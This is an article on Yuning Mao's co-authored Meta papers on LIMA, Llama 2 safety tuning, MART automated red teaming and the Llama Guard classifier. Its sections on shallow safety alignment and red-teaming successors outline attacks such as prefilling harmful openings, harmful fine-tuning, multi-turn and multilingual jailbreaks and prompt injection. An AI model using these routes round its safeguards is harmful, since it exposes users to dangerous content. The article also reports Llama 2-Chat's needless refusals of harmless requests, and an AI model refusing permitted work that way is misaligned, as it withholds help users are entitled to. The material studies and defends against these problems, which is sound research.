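# Yuning Mao and Meta's work on safeguarding open-weight language models

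## From text summarization to LIMA, 2017 to May 2023

Yuning Mao researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Mao joined Meta in June 2022 and co-wrote five papers, which appeared between May 2023 and February 2024, on aligning and safeguarding the company's Llama language models. Meta publishes the trained parameters of these models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. This makes them harder to safeguard than models available only through a company's servers, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model.

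All five papers have several authors, and Mao has no known essay, interview or talk on AI risk, so each paper's claims belong to all its authors. Mao is sixth of 15 authors on *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, sixth of 11 on Llama Guard and seventh of 12 on Rainbow Teaming. On MART, Mao is the last of eight authors and a contact author, which in this field often indicates a supervising role. Llama 2 has a much longer author list. Safety was one part of Mao's job. The Org's career profile, *Yuning Mao*, credits Mao with contributions to the post-training of Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3; work on code generation came later.

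Before joining Meta, Mao earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then studied for a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from 2017 to 2022 under Jiawei Han, working on text generation and summarization. *Yuning Mao*, a speaker biography on the conference-talk site Underline, also lists question answering and taxonomy construction as research topics. Mao is first author of CiteSum, on summarizing scientific papers with limited supervision, and of UniPELT, on adapting a language model by training only a small part of its parameters. LIMA addresses the related question of how little it takes to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

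Mao's current position is unclear. The Org describes the Meta job as current but, in the same sentence, gives an end date of August 2025. Another online profile lists Mao in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described the lab as an AI research unit that Meta created in 2025. A directory entry, also titled *Yuning Mao* and with a review date of April 2026, still lists Mao at Meta AI. That entry wrongly gives Mao a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, so it is weak evidence about the job too.

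### How developers turn a language model into an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model given a question may repeat it, make up more questions or discuss the subject without answering.

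Everything after that is post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score can represent helpfulness, safety or a mix of both. In this literature, "alignment" mostly means post-training of this kind, which is narrower than its meaning in debates about whether advanced AI will share human aims.

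Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the weaknesses. An adversarial prompt is an input written to cause such misbehavior. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, an attacker can also fine-tune the model on new data or control the software that produces its answers token by token.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

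By early 2023 developers were fine-tuning on datasets of up to millions of examples and collecting human preferences on a similar scale. Zhou and colleagues suspected that most of this was unnecessary. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write in many registers, including that of a helpful expert, and post-training selects that one. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough. The experiment tests this prediction, so it provides indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

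The team assembled 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 400, half of them from science and technology forums. Another 200 came from wikiHow articles, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. The team wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform answers, so they kept only Stack Exchange answers that scored at least 10, ran between 1,200 and 4,096 characters and were not written in the first person. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, on this set, without reinforcement learning or a reward model. During training the model's predictions on held-out text got worse while its answers got better, so the team chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts.

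In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of one other model at a time, marking which answer was better or that neither was significantly better. LIMA's answer was equal or preferred in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model that the team fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

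"Equal or preferred" credits every tie to LIMA, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. The annotators preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases and Bard in 42%. The 58% against Bard does not show that people liked LIMA more, since Bard's share would also rise if the ties went to Bard. (Two identical systems would each score 100% if annotators called every pair a tie.) The annotators chose the answer they found better, and no one in this comparison checked answers against a key. A second group of authors wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, but according to the paper the two groups had significant contact beforehand, which left shared assumptions in the data. Even so, it was surprising in May 2023 that a thousand examples could produce a model competitive with commercial products on everyday requests. When the authors graded 50 answers by hand, they judged half excellent and failed six.

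To find out why so few examples sufficed, the team fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, though the team acknowledges that the two sources also differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as many examples, with the same standard of diversity and quality, brought no measurable improvement. This last finding drew the most attention but is also the most open to doubt, because it relies on a single data source and a grader that scored helpfulness.

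A smaller experiment fits the hypothesis better. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After retraining with 30 sample dialogues added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

Safety got much less attention, with only 13 training prompts that had some toxic or malicious content. Each was paired with an answer that refused in whole or in part and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It declined plain cases, such as a request for a celebrity's address, but did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user described wanting to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a medicine. A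 handful of examples therefore looked least sufficient for safety, where a wrong answer could do harm. Thirty prompts are too few for a precise rate, and none came from a determined attacker. The authors say that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often lead to a weak response.

### The dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had an aligned model, such as the chat version of Llama 2, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked where it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and safety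 disclaimers.

The same group then prompted base models, without changing their parameters, with general instructions and three sample answers in a chat assistant's style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses on a five-point scale. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, and its fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also scored slightly higher than its RLHF version, 4.74 to 4.67. The smallest Llama 2 scored lower than its RLHF version, with the widest gap on safety, 4.29 to 5.

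This is good evidence that most of the content of an answer comes from pretraining. The token counts are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the aligned model had already steered, and because tokens differ greatly in importance. A single "cannot" near the start can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions. Lin and colleagues also accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agent work may still require fine-tuning.

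Results in mathematics challenged the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time, and scored them on standard tests with known answers. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with the constant b fitted for each model and task. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as LIMA would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added.

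Their clearest result comes from fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of the test questions correctly, and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy in 0.24%. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on questions that need several steps of factual reasoning, so preference scores do not always mislead. But LIMA's headline figures are preference scores, and its claim that more data does not help rests on ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings of single answers, which do not test accuracy either.

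Raghavendra and two colleagues, however, did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and has an interest in the answer. They also take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples "saturate" performance on a task, which is stronger than anything in LIMA's definition. Still, their description of the hypothesis as "at best, an over-simplification" seems fair for reasoning tasks.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued instead that even hard reasoning needs few examples. The paper's corresponding author, Pengfei Liu, was the second author of LIMA. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, on 800 problems with long worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 problems from a standard collection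 lowered its accuracy to 6.5%. According to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*, an earlier version trained on 817 examples, which scored 57.1% on the 2024 exam, reached 44.6 on the 2025 exam soon after it took place, so the gain was not just memory of old questions.

It is unclear how far this supports LIMA, because the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, and the 800 examples came on top of a great deal of post-training. The examples also took a lot of work to produce. Ye and colleagues filtered them from tens of millions of problems and took the solutions from strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that if demonstrations are good enough, fine-tuning may teach behaviour that the model would never have produced by itself, and that a small number of examples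 does not rule this out. The best evidence in LIMO for the importance of pretraining is a comparison with an older Qwen model of the same size and architecture, whose pretraining data were weaker in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same data, the older model scored only 10.0% on the 2024 exam.

Much of the quarrel comes from words like "knowledge" and "format", which LIMA never defines. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity, and theirs is the most careful test so far. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

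$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it has access to the model. The program may contain training examples, a small set of extra parameters or just a prompt, all compressed, so very different ways of adapting a model can be measured on the same scale. The hypothesis then becomes that, given a pretrained model, this length is small for many tasks that are complex in themselves.

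Adapting a model to some tasks takes very little information. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. Much larger programs hardly improved on that. In response to Raghavendra, Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that a good score can take little information while the last points take far more, so the hypothesis must be stated for a specific score. The base version of SmolLM3, a small open model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best result on GSM8K, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for fully post-trained models. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

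The length of the shortest program cannot be computed, so all these figures are upper bounds. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which was most of the work in LIMO's case. The new definition is weaker than the old one because it says only that adaptation takes little information and drops the claim that alignment teaches only format. The part of LIMA's hypothesis that has held up is the claim about quantity. For open-weight models, the paper also suggests comparing how long a program a harmful task requires with and without the model. The difference shows how much releasing the weights helps an attacker.

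None of these tests deals with attacks on a model's safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied such attacks in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found the training superficial in a more worrying sense, because its effect came mostly from the first few words of a response. On 330 harmful requests, the smallest chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The corresponding base model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with a suitable refusal phrase. The aligned and base models' token probabilities for a harmful answer differed widely over the first few tokens but only slightly afterwards.

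A model like this has learned to start a refusal but has otherwise changed little. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. Six fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples raised it from 1.5% to 87.9%. The researchers improved resistance to several attacks by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so the shallowness comes at least partly from the training data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also describes current safety training as shallow in this way, and proposes a method that puts an explicit assessment of the request before the answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that studies tracing refusals to particular model components do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top, or that post-training affects only style.

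Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose how its answers begin and can fine-tune it, so both attacks are possible as soon as it is released. The chat model that Qi and colleagues broke in six fine-tuning steps had received far more safety training than LIMA, which had only 13 safety examples.

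## Llama 2 and MART: training safety into the model, July to November 2023

Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on a version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat models to be safe. Meta also released the base models, which had no such training. It had chosen not to filter toxic text out of their pretraining data, partly so that people could use the models for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it advised developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning.

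### How Meta trained the chat models

For general fine-tuning, the Llama 2 team reached a conclusion similar to LIMA's. They set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results from 27,540 of their own. For safety, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw an unsafe response, then wrote the answer the model should give. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then, if possible, offered further information. After a few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and the team switched to RLHF.

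This second stage took far more human work. Annotators compared pairs of answers, judging some pairs for helpfulness and others for safety, and Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in all. The two goals can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them. Meta therefore trained two reward models, one for each goal. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the training minimised

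$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The margin m is larger where annotators had a stronger preference, so those pairs need a wider gap in scores to reach the same loss. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety reward model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher 94.3% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when they saw almost no difference.

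In the next step, called rejection sampling, the chat model produced several answers to each prompt and the team fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score. The team also trained the last versions with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The team also used context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, which made the model's answer safer. They then fine-tuned the model on the safer answer paired with the prompt alone, so that it would answer this way without the instruction. The method tended to make answers that were already good vaguer, so the team kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

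### Human red teaming and its results

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta trained the model on what they found, then had them attack the next version. It measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. These are real gains against the attacks Meta's testers thought of, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models would resist attackers with different ideas.

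Meta also had people rate the models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority vote decided the rating. The Llama 2-Chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than ChatGPT and Falcon, an open-weight model from another developer, and two other open models did worse. Across the models, multi-turn conversations drew more unsafe responses than single prompts. Touvron and colleagues warn that the results depend on the prompts and the rating guidelines. Meta wrote both, which probably helped its own models.

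Falcon's violation rate was low partly because its answers were very short, which left little room for unsafe content but also made the model less helpful. Readers therefore can't use the violation rate alone to distinguish a careful model from an unhelpful one.

### Refusing harmless requests

The main criticism of Llama 2-Chat was that it refused too much. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about killing time at an airport or buying a can of coke, and read every answer themselves. With Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation, the 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of these prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Llama 2-Chat did worst on prompts whose context made a violent word harmless, such as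 questions about video games, fully refusing 24 of 25. Röttger and colleagues blame the model's oversensitivity to particular words.

Touvron and colleagues had found something similar but gave it less emphasis. They trained six versions of the model, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they made up only about 0.05% of responses to ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, which the model refused. Helpfulness also fell sharply on some prompts, even though the average did not. Asked to play someone with strong opinions about pizza, the version with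 all the safety data turned down a slice and objected to the word "abomination". Its helpfulness score on that prompt was 0.04, compared with 0.84 for the version with no safety data. Touvron and colleagues conceded that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far".

The figures of 0.05% and 38% are compatible, because most people's questions do not sound dangerous. XSTest shows what triggers needless refusals, but not how often a typical user would meet them. Without the system prompt, full refusals on the test fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%, so the prompt accounted for a large part of the problem and the training for much of the rest. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after this and other criticism. Mistral's less cautious 7-billion-parameter model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

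It is less clear how far later Llama models improved. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta built separate tests of violations and refusals for the Llama 3.1 generation and tuned the models to balance the two. This shows that Meta took the complaint seriously, but it does not measure the later models against Llama 2.

### One round of MART

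By this point researchers used reward models for much of the judging, but people still wrote most of the attacks. *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write the attacks. Mao's co-authors included Jiawei Han, Mao's former doctoral supervisor.

The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on LIMA's examples and 2,852 from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset. They used the resulting model as the starting point for both an attacker and a target. They also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts without answers, sorted them by topic and style of attack, and set aside roughly 700 for testing. They first trained the attacker to take one seed prompt and produce another of the same topic and style.

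Each round starts from prompts that worked in the round before. The attacker writes variants of them, the target answers, and the two reward models from Llama 2 score each answer for safety, s_s, and helpfulness, s_h. If the safety score is below a threshold, the prompt counts as a successful attack and becomes training data for the attacker. An answer becomes training data for the target only if

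$$s_s > \theta_s \quad \text{and} \quad s_h > \theta_h$$

The best thresholds in the team's tests were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. Ge and colleagues give three scored answers that show the effect:

- An answer that supplied what the prompt asked for scored 0.02 for safety and 0.61 for helpfulness. The attack had succeeded, so the prompt goes to the attacker and the answer is useless to the target.
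- A flat refusal scored 0.91 and 0.27. It was safe but fell short on helpfulness, so neither model learns from it.
- An answer that named the legal problem and then offered lawful alternatives scored 0.91 and 0.85. It passes both thresholds, and the target trains on it.

The helpfulness threshold is meant to keep the target model from learning to always refuse. Too few answers passed in the first round, so the team added some generated by context distillation. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt for the same reason.

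### What MART achieved

The team compared the target model after four rounds with its starting point and with three commercial-grade models. They tested the models on their own prompts and a set from Anthropic, and used the safety reward model and human raters to measure violations.

| Test set and judge | Before MART | After MART | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set, reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
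| Own test set, humans | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Anthropic set, reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic set, humans | 12.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The abstract reports an 84.7% reduction on the team's own test set, as measured by the safety reward model. Human raters found a reduction of a little over half. The team had used the same reward model to select the answers that the target model trained on. Such training pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it wrongly scores highly, so the score can improve faster than the behaviour does.

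The results on the team's own test set fit this explanation. Before MART, the reward model scored answers more harshly than people did, and afterwards it scored them more leniently. But on the same prompts it also scored ChatGPT and GPT-4 more leniently than people did, and OpenAI had trained those models without it. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how the reward model scores well-trained chat models in general. On Anthropic's prompts, after MART it still scored answers more harshly than people did, and the two reductions are closer, at about 74% and 60%.

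Ge and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran the human check to address it. They reply that the two measures agree on how systems compare, and both do rank the five models in the same order on both test sets. This is good evidence that MART helped and that Llama 2-Chat remained safer. But matching rankings don't support the 84.7% figure, and the human figures are the better guide to the size of the effect.

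More than half of the improvement came in the first round, when the violation rate measured by the reward model fell to 15.4%. The next three rounds brought it to 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8%. The attacker's new prompts succeeded 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% of the time over the four rounds. The team stopped after the fourth because so few attacks worked that they could not easily gather enough data for another round. They suspected that further gains would need outside help, such as human red teamers or other kinds of attack.

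The researchers also tried other attackers in the same loop. GCG, a method that appends an optimised string of odd-looking text to a prompt, drew the most harmful responses in round one but lost its effectiveness after the target had one round of safety training. Prompting a model for new attacks without training it worked least well. Both results support MART's central idea that the attacker should keep learning as the target changes.

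Helpfulness scores on 480 everyday questions fell by 3% to 4% between round one and round four. The drop is small, but the annotators had instructions to leave out harmful and adversarial prompts, so these questions were a poor test for the kind of refusal that XSTest measures. MART also saved less human labour than its total of about 2,400 new prompts suggests, because it used reward models that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons.

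### Successors, 2025 and 2026

Ge and colleagues worked with single prompts and left conversations and reinforcement learning to later work. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) took up both in *MTSA*. They trained an attacker to plan a conversation of up to five turns, and trained the target on how the whole conversation ended. They also reran MART on two smaller models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, three rounds of MART cut the MTSA attacker's success rate from 50.5% to 36.5%, and MTSA cut it to 24.0%. MTSA had an advantage here because its target had trained against the same family of attackers. On CoSafe, a separate test of conversations where lower scores are safer, MART reduced the model's score from 39.4 to 22.8, and MTSA reduced it to 15.4.

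So training on single prompts carries over to conversations, but works less well there than training on conversations. Guo and colleagues also fault MART for reducing the model's general ability. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 71.4 to 66.2 with MART, but only to 70.2 with MTSA. Their evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent, because their results table shows wrongful refusals falling under both methods, but they report a 5.62% increase for MTSA in the text.

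Language is another gap. Singhania and colleagues at Amazon built a tool that attacks models over five turns in seven languages, without retraining the models, and argue that earlier automated methods covered only English or single turns. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the tool succeeded in 27.0% of English conversations, 51.5% of Hindi ones and 65.4% of Japanese ones. Meta officially supports Hindi but not Japanese. These rates depend heavily on which model judges the attacks. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a safety classifier from Meta, the rates were four to five times lower, but a manual review suggested that the classifier was missing real violations.

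A more basic criticism concerns taking turns. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that when attack and defence alternate in separate phases, the attacker overfits to old weaknesses and the defender is always behind. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both parts and learns continuously. An attacker policy π_A writes a prompt y_A, a defender policy π_D gives an answer y_D, and a reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1:

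$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy, every answer scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, so the defender has a safe option against any prompt. They accept that real training may not reach equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only what the reward model scores as safe, which is the same weakness that inflated MART's headline figure.

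Self-RedTeam handles over-refusal better than MART. Its attacker also disguises harmless requests as dangerous ones and earns a reward if the defender refuses them. The method cut attack success by up to 95% on models already trained with RLHF.

*ACEA* (2026) counts Self-RedTeam among five recent methods that train attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning. In such training, the attacker may settle on a few tricks that work. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which rewards the attacker at every turn of a conversation, reports that its training algorithm tends to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender exposed to unfamiliar ones. Meta's Rainbow Teaming, which came after MART, explicitly aimed for variety. *ReSI* (2026) criticizes MART and similar methods for repeating a fixed training procedure. Its own method chooses new attacks, training methods and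 data mixtures in each round.

The largest successor to MART is described in *GPT-Red*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. The paper places MART among earlier work that either prompted models to act as attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few settings. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against many defenders at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker had often ended up using only a narrow set of strategies.

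GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time in a type of scenario held out from that training. MART dealt only with requests for forbidden content, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far had less training on those requests and on multi-turn conversations.

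## Llama Guard: a separate classifier for prompts and responses, from December 2023

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a safeguard model, a separate model that labels a chat model's prompts and responses as safe or unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. Unlike MART and its successors, it does not try to change how the chat model behaves. Meta was already advising developers to filter all of Llama 2's inputs and outputs. The obvious tools for this were services for moderating online content, such as OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

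In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticized these services for four reasons. None assessed the user and the assistant separately, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Each enforced a fixed policy that developers could not adapt to their own rules. The companies offered only remote access, so nobody else could fine-tune the models. The models were also small, which made them less capable than large language models. Publishing Llama Guard's parameters solved the access problem, and the design had to address the other three.

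### How Llama Guard works

Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest and cheapest to run. Its input is one block of text that starts with an instruction to check either the user's prompts or the assistant's responses. A risk taxonomy (a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions) follows, then the conversation and the format for the answer. The model writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

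Each of the two words is a single token, so the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token can serve as a score:

$$s = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{task}, \text{taxonomy}, \text{conversation})$$

Developers can block everything above a low value of s to catch more harm, or set the threshold higher to reduce false alarms.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the user's question "safe", since it is harmless, and the assistant's reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning. A single verdict on the whole exchange would not show which side was unsafe. One model can do both checks because only the wording of the instruction changes between them.

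The team's taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers crimes that fit none of the others. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a fully supportive reply counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources. Inan and colleagues called this a sample taxonomy and expected developers to supply their own.

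For training data, the team took opening prompts from a set of conversations Anthropic had collected about harmlessness, and had a Llama model write a mix of compliant answers and refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and response. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs, with a quarter held out for testing. The categories are very uneven, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on self-harm. The test set therefore has only about two dozen self-harm prompts.

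A model trained on these pairs alone might memorise Meta's six categories and apply them regardless of the list a developer supplied. The team therefore altered some training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". An answer explaining how to make an illegal drug, for example, becomes "safe" once the drugs category is gone, so the model has to use the supplied list to label it correctly. The team also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not learn a fixed code for each category.

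### What the first tests showed

Two quantities describe how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually costs precision. The paper's main measure, AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. With precision p written as a function of recall r, it is

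$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of unsafe items in the test set, about 0.48 for Meta's own prompts.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

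Llama Guard's wide leads on Meta's own data mostly show that its training worked. Meta's red team labelled the test items using the taxonomy Llama Guard was trained on, while the other services use different ones. OpenAI's service, for example, has no category for guns and illegal weapons, and scored 0.035 on prompts about them, compared with 0.798 for Llama Guard. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison because it can also take a policy in its prompt. GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard caught 86.4%, but only 71.7% of what GPT-4 flagged was unsafe, compared with 88.0% for Llama Guard.

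The two outside test sets are more informative. OpenAI's set follows OpenAI's policy, which gave its service the advantage, and Llama Guard still came within 0.009. With two to four examples per category in its prompt, it reached 0.872 and overtook the service. ToxicChat consists of real users' exchanges with chatbots, and none of the systems had trained on it. Llama Guard led there too, though by much less than on Meta's data. (Scores from different test sets are not comparable, because AUPRC also depends on how common unsafe items are.)

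These results are weaker evidence that Llama Guard follows a new policy. On OpenAI's set it scored 0.837 with Meta's own categories in the prompt, so switching to OpenAI's categories added only 0.010. The two companies ban much of the same content, so this test cannot show whether the model would follow a very different policy. Fine-tuning made more difference. After training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

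Inan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the fine-tuning data and most of the pretraining data were in English, so they do not guarantee Llama Guard's performance in other languages. They also do not claim that the labels cover their whole policy. Like any language model, Llama Guard may be vulnerable to prompt injection. It also has no safety training for use as a chatbot.

### Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4

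Llama Guard 2, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, appears in Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (April 2024). Its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, credits only the "Llama Team", so it is unclear whether Mao worked on the model. Meta replaced the original six categories with 11 from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, hoping that a common standard would make safeguard models easier to compare. The new categories include privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. Meta left out two of the consortium's categories, elections and defamation, because judging them requires up-to-date facts.

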